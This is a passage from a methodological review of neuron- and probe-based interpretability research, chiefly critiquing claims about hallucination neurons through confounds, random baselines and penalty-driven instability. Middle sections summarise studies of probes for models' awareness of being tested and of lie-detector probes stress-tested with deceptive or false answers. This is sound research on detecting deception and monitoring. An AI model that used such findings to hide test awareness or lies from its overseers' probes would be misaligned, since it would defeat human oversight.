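Neuroscientists often make the related mistake of pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

Tuning can also leak information from the test set. If a researcher tries ten penalty strengths, tests each on the same 200 answers and reports the best result, the test set has become part of the search. The best of ten useless classifiers with independent results would have an accuracy of about 55%. The bias is usually smaller in practice because the settings give similar results. Researchers can easily avoid it by tuning on a separate validation set and using the test set once.

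Gao and colleagues don't say whether they tuned their penalty on data separate from the TriviaQA answers behind their reported accuracies. If they didn't, those accuracies are somewhat inflated. The results on biomedical questions are less likely to have this problem, since the paper doesn't describe any tuning on those questions.

### What else goes with the label

A confound is something other than the behavior that differs between the two groups of examples. Properly splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't remove the confound, because it is present in both sets.

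By design, the labels in the H-neuron study depend on whether the tokens state the answer, as well as on whether the answer is false. Only the answer tokens of false responses are labeled 1, so the 2,000 responses, with two training rows each, give 1,000 positive rows and 3,000 negative ones. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model states its answer, true or false. The label is always 0 when the neuron is inactive and is 1 half the time when it is active. Knowing the neuron's state therefore reduces the uncertainty about a row's label from about 0.81 bits to 0.5 bits, or by 38%, even though the neuron doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

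Gao and colleagues put true answers in the negative class to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim. This prevents such a neuron from solving the task alone, but giving it a positive weight can still improve the regression's fit, and that weight would make it an H-neuron.

The detection results can't come from this shortcut, because the test used only answer tokens, half of them from true responses, so a neuron that only marks answers would score 50%. The intervention results are more vulnerable to it. Amplifying neurons that mark the start of an answer might make a model more likely to answer a question with a false premise instead of objecting, which would look like over-compliance. This possibility would be easy to check by training a classifier on answer tokens alone and seeing whether it selects the same neurons.

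The questions also carry information about the label. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes what a detector learns about the model from what it learns about the question. When Llama 3 8B answered ParaRel, a set of factual questions, its success rates in individual subject areas were skewed toward 0 or 1, so a detector could do well by recognizing the subject. It could also recognize yes-or-no questions, which a model gets right half the time by guessing, or questions with incomplete answer keys. For example, Daniel Bernoulli worked in several fields, but if the key lists only physics, the other correct answers count as hallucinations.

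Seo and colleagues estimate how well a detector could do from the question alone and subtract this from its full performance. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on shortcuts in the question. Gao and colleagues probably make this problem worse by selecting questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The questions a model always gets right tend to be about famous things and those it always gets wrong about obscure ones, so a neuron that responds to rare names would look like a hallucination neuron.

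Response length is a simpler confound. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the query type and another grouping variable raised it to only 0.858. But on targeted questions with uniformly short answers, length did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.449. Length is therefore a less likely explanation for detectors of false trivia answers, which are also short.

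One check is to score the detector separately within groups of answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this with a detector that uses a model's internal states. Its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four groups, so length can't account for most of its performance.

### Probes that learned the format

Some recent studies measured how much a confound can mislead. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages. But benchmark questions also differ in format, for example by listing four options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from test context by rewriting chat messages as benchmark-style questions and adding conversational prompts from a test dataset.

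A probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the usual way, classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat messages. But it had learned the format, so it also classified 94.5% of the rewritten chat messages as tests and none of the conversational test prompts. Length wasn't the cue, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and chat messages. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone had almost no effect.

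Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognized all the conversational test prompts. These results show that the original error was avoidable, but not that the new probe detects testing in general. The prompts used to train and evaluate it came from the same few sources, so it may have learned to tell those sources apart. When Devbunova gave it 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it classified none of them as tests.

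Lie detectors have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on data that reversed the usual link between truth and another property. In one dataset, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer came in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so a probe that detected obedience instead of truth would prefer the false answer. A second dataset used a scoring rule that rewarded errors, which made false answers more likely than true ones. In a third, the model played a character who privately held a false belief.

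Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including some where the answer conflicted with an instruction. Since all the probes were linear, the comparison suggests that the training data was a large part of the problem, though the new probe may still be vulnerable to other confounds.

More examples of the same kind won't reveal that a method has found a feature of the dataset instead of the behavior. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared directions meant to represent a model's awareness of being tested. Two directions built from separate halves of the data with the same prompt wording agreed much more closely than two built from different wordings of the same concept. Splitting the data in half without also varying the wording would have made the result look stable.

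### Do hallucination neurons transfer to other subjects?

If H-neurons track hallucination itself, a classifier trained on trivia should also detect hallucinations about law or science. Vaddi and Vaddi (*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, 2026) tested this in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, trained a separate sparse classifier on each dataset, and tested every classifier on all six. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models.

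| Domain | Task | Trained on the same domain | Trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Open trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Legal | Choose one of five case holdings | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Financial | Classify sentiment, three classes | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Choose one of four answers | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Moral | Judge an action, two classes | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Vulnerable or not | 0.585 | 0.510 |

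Over all pairs, AUROC averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini, and had no clear relation to model size. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the within-domain average only slightly, to 0.806. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different populations of hallucination neurons.

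The results support the practical warning that a detector trained on trivia may be nearly useless on another benchmark. Support for the conclusion about neurons is much weaker, because each domain has only one dataset and the datasets differ in far more than subject.

"Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, including errors that hardly count as invented facts, such as calling a neutral financial sentence positive or missing a vulnerability in code. If the labels mean different things in different datasets, even a perfect detector of invented facts would fail to transfer. But this can't fully explain the drop across domains, because without the financial and code datasets, the averages are still about 0.83 within domains and 0.60 across them.

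The datasets also differ in answer format. Transfer was by far the best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains involve structured reasoning, but law and science are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, and Devbunova's results show how strongly a probe can respond to that format.

Some transfers were worse than guessing. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence of opposite hallucination mechanisms, but a bias in the model's answers could explain it much more simply. Suppose a model says "yes" in 80% of its errors and 40% of its correct answers. A probe that only detects "yes" will have an AUROC of 0.70. On a dataset where those rates are swapped, its AUROC will be 0.30. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study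 of truth probes, recommends separating the output symbol from the meaning of the answer for this kind of reason. It also warns that a result below chance doesn't by itself show that a model has lost the truth.

Nor did Vaddi and Vaddi use quite the same score as the original study. Their formula leaves out CETT's division by the length of the layer's whole output:

$$\mathrm{score}_j = a_j \,\lVert w_{\text{out},j} \rVert$$

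This score keeps the activation's sign and grows when the whole layer is more active. AUROC isn't affected if every score in a dataset shifts by the same amount, but it can change if some prompts activate the layer more than others. How much this contributed to the gap is unclear.

Individual results are also noisy because the test sets contained only 26 to 264 examples. For financial questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's main results give a within-domain AUROC of 0.890, but its robustness analysis gives 0.662 (95% interval 0.529 to 0.777). The averages are more trustworthy, since the robustness analysis gives a within-domain mean of 0.793, close to the original 0.783.

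Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons in three models and found no significant effect on the error rate. Silencing the neurons changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points within the same domain. This result doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance instead.

Transfer looks considerably better when the task stays the same. Averaged over the six models, the trivia-trained classifiers of Gao and colleagues were about 79% accurate on TriviaQA, 71% on biomedical questions and 69% on NQ-Open, compared with 50% for guessing. If subject matter were the main obstacle, the classifiers should have done better on the general questions in NQ-Open than on the biomedical ones.

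Cavus and colleagues found the same in Gemma 3 4B, where a classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. Across all six pairs of their three question-answering datasets, the AUROC averaged 0.73 on transfer, compared with 0.83 within a dataset. That gap is less than half the size of the one in the transfer study, although it comes from a single model.

Of the classifiers that Cavus and colleagues trained, the one trained on biomedical questions scored highest on its own dataset but transferred worst. It reached 0.969 on biomedical questions but only 0.626 on trivia, so it may have learned a cue specific to the biomedical data. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model declined ten times would be labeled "hallucinated". They judged answers by matching text, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently.

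Good transfer can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the lies came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template instead of deception. The three question-answering datasets also share a format, which may help H-neuron classifiers transfer between them. Separating the effects of subject and format would take a design like Devbunova's: trivia and biomedical questions, each in open and multiple-choice form, with the same rule for what counts as a hallucination.

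## Better than which random neurons?

Even on fresh data with no obvious confound, a detector's accuracy means little until we know how well other neurons would do. Gao and colleagues compared the H-neurons with the same number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model. Comparisons like this are common but weak, because a set of neurons can beat random ones for reasons unrelated to the behavior.

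### Why random neurons are easy to beat

Suppose a researcher picks nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, all from the layer (of 32) where the behavior is easiest to read. About 75% of random sets of nine contain no neuron from that layer. If only 10% of the model's neurons are active on the task, about 39% of random sets contain no active neuron. Silencing a neuron changes nothing if it is inactive, and little if its output vector is short. Silencing nine neurons that are merely active, in a useful layer and equipped with long output vectors will therefore usually have more effect than silencing nine random ones, whatever the behavior is.

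*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used this baseline for a neural network that processes sound. Silencing neurons specific to one class of sound mainly impaired recognition of that class, while silencing the same number of random neurons had little or no effect. This shows that the chosen neurons matter more than typical ones, but not whether they matter more than other neurons that are just as active on the same recordings.

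### Closer matches

One easy improvement is to draw the comparison neurons from the same layers as the chosen ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) did this after matching 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M with neurons in GPT-2. Silencing the matched neurons harmed Pythia's text prediction far more than silencing 2,672 others with the same distribution over layers.

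Neurons in the same layer still differ in how often and how strongly they activate, so a closer comparison also matches these. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired features that respond to a single token with random features of similar activation at the same positions. Over 2,626 pairs in Gemma 2 2B, ablating the single-token features did more damage than ablating the random ones. This held even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so activation size alone can't explain the difference.

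Other effects shrink under this kind of matching. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compared features selected in a study of multiple-choice errors with random features that were active on the same run. The effect grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases with selected features and 46.6% of cases with random ones.

Two equally active neurons may also add very different amounts to the residual stream. To control for this, let $v_C$ be the total contribution of the chosen neurons $C$ in a layer. A random set $R$ from that layer is a fair match if its total contribution is about as long:

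$$v_C = \sum_{j \in C} a_j\, w_{\text{out},j}, \qquad \bigl|\,\lVert v_R \rVert - \lVert v_C \rVert\,\bigr| \le \tau\, \lVert v_C \rVert$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoder features, adding them in random order until the lengths agree. The random set may need many more members than the chosen one, since its members are often weaker and partly cancel each other.

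A harder test compares the chosen neurons with others whose activations correlate strongly with theirs. If the others do equally well, the chosen neurons still detect the behavior, but they are not unique. Cavus and colleagues found something similar in their retest. Suppressing H-neurons shifted accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did, but the search appeared to have picked representatives of larger correlated groups.

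Researchers can also compare the chosen neurons with random directions, each a random mixture of all the neurons in a layer. If a few random directions predict the behavior as well as a few chosen neurons, the layer contains information about the behavior, but single neurons have no special role in carrying it.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a bold claim against several such controls in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They searched for neurons with strong activations across four very different prompts, counting the channels of attention matrices as neurons too. Silencing 90 of about 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced its accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Silencing 90 random neurons lowered its general-knowledge score only from 71.3% to 70.6%, but this comparison is weak evidence by itself because the first 90 were selected for being strongly active. The better evidence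 is that silencing neurons with large norms, random neurons matched by module, or much larger random sets did not reproduce the collapse.

### How many random sets are enough?

One random set isn't enough, because random sets differ. The usual test draws $B$ of them under the chosen matching rule and measures each in the same way as the chosen set. If $T(C)$ is the result for the chosen set and $T(R_b)$ the result for the $b$-th random set, then

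$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T(R_b) \ge T(C)\}}{B + 1}$$

This is the formula used to compare a trained BERT with its random copies. If the chosen set were another random draw, each of the $B + 1$ sets would be equally likely to rank first, so the chosen set would do so with probability $1/(B+1)$.

This limits how small the p-value can be. With five random sets, as in the comparison with GPT-2's neurons, it can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the effect. With twenty sets the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 sets. Some software doesn't add 1 to the numerator and denominator, so it reports p = 0 when no random set has an effect as large as that of the chosen neurons. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that this understates the p-value by about $1/B$.

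Papers often report how many standard deviations separate the chosen set from the random average. This can mislead if a few random sets do great damage. When Ji and colleagues silenced 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, its general-knowledge score didn't fall, but its score on a mathematics benchmark dropped from 94.2% to 63.8%. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) compared neurons for Python constructs with 200 random sets and avoided standard deviations because the random results had a long tail. For 14 of 16 constructs, removing the chosen neurons did more damage than removing a random set did on average.

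### The comparison has to search too

The random-set test assumes that the chosen set could have been one of the random draws. This is false on the discovery data, because the researcher chose the set for doing well there. For example, the ten best noise neurons in Gemma 3 4B correctly classify about 63% of the 2,000 examples used to select them. A probe fitted to ten arbitrary noise neurons would correctly classify about 53% of the same examples. The chosen ten would easily beat 99 random sets and get p = 0.01, although no neuron is related to the label.

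Rankings by estimated causal effect have the same problem. Some estimate how much the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts moves the output by multiplying that change by the gradient of the output. A forum commenter objected to one such result, arguing that sorting by gradient would turn up a few powerful neurons even if the neurons were random. The researcher replied that the top-ranked neurons also had activation peaks about twice as high as average. But a ranking that rewards large changes in activation will tend to select neurons with high peaks, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

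A better baseline is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole search many times, which shows how good a set of neurons the search finds by luck. For interventions, a useful variant is to select neurons for an unrelated behavior with the same method and test whether they affect the target behavior just as much.

The post *verified knowledge extraction from language models relations* describes a search of about 396,000 directions in a model's weights, which found apparent matches for all 13 programming idioms it looked for. None of 500 random directions matched, but a random search as wide as the real one found matches at about the same rate. The post is a weak source, since the forum LessWrong rejected it under a rule against AI-written posts, but it is easy to make the same mistake of comparing a wide search with a much smaller random one.

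Some findings still hold when compared with shuffled labels. Wilam looked for neurons that respond to a Python construct, such as a `for` loop, more than to the same word in a comment, string or name. For all 31 constructs tested, the pattern of responses with the real labels was at least seven times as strong as the 95th percentile with shuffled labels.

A plain shuffle of the labels also breaks their link to any confound, so a detector that relies on the confound will still beat the shuffled baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will restore the right answer when transplanted. States from earlier positions do so more often, so a probe could succeed using position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position,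 so that probes trained on shuffled labels can use position too. The real probes still did better, with AUROCs higher by 0.28 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A powerful probe can learn a task while using little information from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

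| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have reached nearly the same score by memorizing words. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

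*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the model's representations, which also penalizes a probe that needs much effort or data. Selectivity is best used to compare probes on the same task, since its absolute value depends on how hard the control task is.

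### A good probe can rescue a bad ranking

Random neurons did surprisingly well in some tests before these problems had a name. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ranked the neurons of several models by the weights of a linear probe, then kept only 20% of them. For parts of speech in BERT, the top 20% gave 90.2% accuracy and a random 20% gave 28.5%. For a more complex grammatical task, the figures were 75.1% and 71.1%. The researchers did not retrain the probe for these tests, which favors the top neurons because the probe had learned to rely on them.

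Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that such tests mix up two things: how well a method ranks neurons and how good its probe is. They used multilingual BERT, which represents a word at each layer by 768 numbers, and called each number a neuron. Nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers gave 156 usable combinations, such as gender in Spanish at layer 2. For each, they ranked the neurons in three ways:

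- "Linear" trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- "Gaussian" assumes that activations follow bell curves and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a probe based on this assumption.
- "Probeless" uses no probe. It ranks neuron $j$ by how much its average activation $q_j$ differs between labels:

$$r_j = \sum_{z,\,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random ranking. They then gave the first $k$ neurons from each of the seven rankings to both the linear and the Gaussian probe, for increasing $k$.

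In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking scored higher than the random one, which scored higher than every reversed ranking, as expected. In many others, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. In still other cases, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one, because too few useful neurons followed a bell curve. A good probe could therefore score high even with a bad ranking.

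With the probe held fixed, top-ranked neurons usually beat random ones, which beat the bottom-ranked ones, so the rankings did contain information. But on small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so memorization may explain part of its success. The Gaussian probe did especially well on parts of speech, where many words, such as pronouns, nearly always have the same label.

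Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model used the neurons. They tried to change one attribute of a predicted word while keeping the word itself, for example turning "makes" into "made". Setting neurons to zero was a poor way to do this. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 in layer 2 without affecting the output. It worked much better to move each neuron toward its average for the other label:

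$$a_j \leftarrow a_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\bigr)$$

with larger factors $\alpha_j$ for higher-ranked neurons. For Spanish gender at layer 2, moving the top 50 neurons of the Probeless ranking changed the gender but kept the word in 37% of predictions. Zeroing the same 50 did so in none.

The ranking of the methods also changed. The Gaussian method had usually done best in the probing tests, but Probeless was the most effective for interventions on multilingual BERT and often needed fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. Their conclusion is sound, but the test may favor Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between label averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the same difference, so its top neurons move farthest. Comparing sets of neurons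 with the same total change would show how much of the advantage remains.

### When a few hundred random neurons are enough

Random neurons can do well because many neurons contain overlapping information. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that many large enough random subsets of a layer in an image network performed about as well as the whole layer on other tasks. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this for hallucination in three medical language models and Llama-3.1-8B, using four sets of medical questions.

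For each model, they took the layer where a linear probe detected hallucinations best, which had 11,008 or 14,336 neurons. They ranked its neurons by how well each separated right from wrong answers, then trained probes on the best $k$ neurons and on $k$ random ones. The probes on the best neurons were clearly better only when $k$ was below about 50, and those on random neurons did as well by about $k = 300$. The table shows the AUROCs, along with the AUROC, calculated from the published counts, of a detector whose only input is which of the four datasets a question comes from.

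| Model | Whole layer | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is spread over many neurons. The last column weakens this conclusion for the medical models. Meditron was wrong on 74% of the questions in one dataset and 5% in another, so a detector could do well just by recognizing which dataset a question came from. Hundreds of random neurons are probably enough for that. Within its two sets of exam questions, Meditron's detectors reached only 0.61 and 0.58. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is stronger, because its detectors reached between 0.79 and 0.97 within each dataset.

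The results also show why a paper should plot accuracy against the number of neurons for both chosen and random sets. A comparison at ten neurons would suggest that a few special neurons detect hallucination, while one at 500 would suggest that the choice of neurons hardly matters, and both can be true. The nine or so H-neurons in Llama-3.1-8B beat nine random ones by 14 points on trivia, but without the rest of the curve we can't tell how many random neurons would have matched them.

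The plot should also include a probe trained on all the neurons, to show how much of the available signal a small set captures. If nine neurons reach 70% and the full probe reaches 72%, the nine contain nearly all the signal a linear probe can find. If the full probe reaches 95%, the nine miss much of that signal. The full probe gives a reliable upper bound only if it is well regularized. In the medical study, probes trained on 500 random neurons beat those trained on the whole layer in all four models, probably because the larger probes overfitted.

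Vankadaru and colleagues also steered the models through the chosen neurons. This changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. After correction, the chosen neurons showed no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect. Like the scaling test by Vaddi and Vaddi, the study measured correctness rather than compliance.

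### Beating random sets for the wrong reason

Even a large advantage over random sets shows only that the chosen units affect the measured quantity. Vicentino's ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, shows how such an advantage can mislead. Vicentino identified sparse autoencoder features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish what the model has learned from what it hasn't. The hope was to use them for calibration, so that the model would answer in the first case and refuse in the second.

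Steering the single best feature had no effect on this. Ablating the top 200 features, or 0.3% of the total, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of random sets of 200, but it also made the model less accurate. Another model, Claude, judged the answers to questions about things the model was supposed to know. Wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% of these questions, and correct ones fell from 8% to none. Because the model answered more of these questions overall (77% instead of 70%), a measure that counted only answers and refusals would have recorded an improvement.

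More random sets would not have revealed the mistake, since the effect was real. Finding it required checking the model's new outputs. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* found a related mismatch in Gemma 2 2B across 950 concepts. The steering vectors with the largest effects on behavior were nearly perpendicular to the sparse autoencoder features for the concepts they were meant to represent. Those features may represent the concepts poorly, but the strength of the steering effect wasn't enough to identify what the vectors encoded.

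## Why do repeated searches pick different neurons?

In the study by Vankadaru and colleagues, a few hundred random neurons detected hallucination about as well as the best few hundred. A search that returns only nine or ten neurons therefore probably leaves out many others that carry much the same information. If researchers repeat the search on new data, they may get a different list that works just as well.

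### How a penalty chooses between near-copies

If two neurons have identical activations, a probe's predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 1 and 0 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.7. The H-neuron search used an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. That penalty is 1 in all three cases, so which weights the search picks depends on details of the software. An L2 penalty adds up the squares, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.58, so the even split has the lowest penalty.

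Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that any strictly convex penalty, such as L2, gives identical variables equal weights, while L1 allows any split between them. Their elastic net combines the two penalties. It chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimize

$$\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

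where $y$ contains the labels and $X$ the activations. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero leaves only the L1 penalty, a method known as the lasso.

Real neurons are rarely exact copies. Suppose that two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In sample A, the first has a correlation of 0.50 with the label and the second 0.48, and in sample B it is the other way round. If all variables have length 1, the formula gives these weights for the two neurons:

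| Penalty | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only ($\lambda_1 = 0.4$) | 0.30 and 0 | 0 and 0.30 |
| L2 only ($\lambda_2 = 0.5$) | 0.22 and 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.22 |
| Elastic net (both) | 0.14 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.14 |

With L1 in sample A, the first neuron gets a weight of 0.50 − $\lambda_1/2$ = 0.30. The second gets a nonzero weight only if its overlap with what the first leaves unexplained is greater than $\lambda_1/2$, or 0.2. That overlap is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.195, so its weight is zero. Two researchers with these samples would name different neurons in the same network. The difference between the samples could easily be luck, because a gap of about 0.02 between the two neurons' correlations with the label is typical with 200 examples, even if both are equally related to it.

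Zou and Hastie simulated a similar case with 40 variables: three groups of five near-copies that affected the outcome, and 25 variables of pure noise. The lasso typically kept 11 variables and the elastic net 16, with a prediction error about a quarter lower. The elastic net's advantage depends on how close the copies are, however. If the labels have length 1 and two weights have the same sign, the weights (before a final rescaling) differ by at most

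$$|\beta_i - \beta_j| \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two variables. The square root is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 but 0.77 for a correlation of 0.7, which guarantees little.

A list of neurons may be short because of the L1 penalty, not because few neurons carry information about the behavior. The lasso can't select more variables than there are examples, and the same generally holds for L1 logistic regression. The H-neuron search had 4,000 training examples, so it could have selected at most about 1.1% of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B, even if every neuron carried information about hallucination. The actual lists are much shorter, and their length depends on the strength of the penalty. In *Neuron 4288*, a web page about one replication, weakening the penalty raised the number of positively weighted neurons from 38 to 219 and moved the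 top neuron to fifth place.

This makes the number of H-neurons hard to interpret. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of MLP neurons, but Gao and colleagues found about 160 H-neurons in Mistral and nine in Llama. They don't report how many each model would have at the same penalty, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the penalty.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan et al., 2026) uses the elastic net to look for neurons associated with errors in particular parts of a citation, such as the author or year. It combines this with stability selection, which repeats the search on resampled data and keeps only the neurons selected often enough. Suppressing the chosen neurons in Qwen2.5-32B improved accuracy, and ablating random ones did not. Combining the two methods makes sense because stability selection can fail badly with L1 alone.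 If each run selects only one of ten nearly identical neurons, and the choice varies evenly among them, each neuron appears in only about 10% of the runs, and the procedure may discard all ten.

### Five diagnostics for the H-neurons

Cavus and colleagues retested the H-neurons with five diagnostics, which they propose as a minimum standard for claims that a few neurons are responsible for a behavior:

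1. **Correlation.** Find each selected neuron's strongest correlation with any unselected neuron. The warning threshold is more than about 30% of the selected neurons having a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative.
2. **Bootstrap stability.** Repeat the search on at least five resampled versions of the training data. It is a warning if the lists' mean Jaccard similarity (for two lists, the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one) is below 0.7.
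3. **L1 against L2.** Refit the probe with an L2 penalty and take the same number of top neurons. It is a warning if they include less than half of the L1 list.
4. **Control intervention.** Compare the effect of scaling the selected neurons with that of scaling random neurons from the same layers.
5. **Overlap across datasets and models.** Repeat the search on other datasets and models. A mean Jaccard similarity at or near zero is a warning.

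They describe the numerical thresholds as empirical guidelines. In Gemma 3 4B, the first three diagnostics gave these results:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 | Bootstrap Jaccard | L1 list also in L2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the biomedical and NQ-Open lists shared none, so no neuron was on all three. The trivia list for Gemma 3 4B and the biomedical list for MedGemma 4B shared three neurons. One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also among the four shared by the trivia and biomedical lists. That makes it a natural candidate for further tests, but Cavus and colleagues did not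 ablate it separately.

They conclude that the search finds neurons that predict hallucination, but that these represent larger correlated groups and aren't a unique location for the behavior. The evidence supports this, although some of it is weaker than the thresholds suggest.

If the search used even a few hundred independent examples, chance can't explain correlations above 0.7 between neurons, but such a correlation doesn't make two neurons interchangeable. If a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.4 with hallucination and 0.7 with another neuron, the other neuron's correlation with hallucination could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.93. Researchers could test interchangeability directly by replacing the selected neurons with the ones most correlated with them and measuring how well those predict hallucination. Cavus and colleagues propose a similar control for interventions but leave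 it for future work.

The Jaccard threshold is strict for short lists. Two lists of four neurons that differ by only one have a similarity of 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.7, although the average over all pairs may still pass. A similarity of 0.47 between two lists of ten means that they share six or seven neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi found almost the same average, 0.467, when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds, and took it as confirmation of a genuine signal. Random lists would almost never overlap, so 0.47 is strong evidence that the search isn't choosing neurons at random, but it is too low to justify treating every neuron on one list as special.

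L1 and L2 lists should overlap little if the neurons come in groups of near-copies. L2 spreads a group's weight over all its members, so a neuron with many near-copies gets a small weight and may rank below an isolated neuron that is less informative. But the L2 list could also be unstable, and Cavus and colleagues don't report what happens to it when they resample the data.

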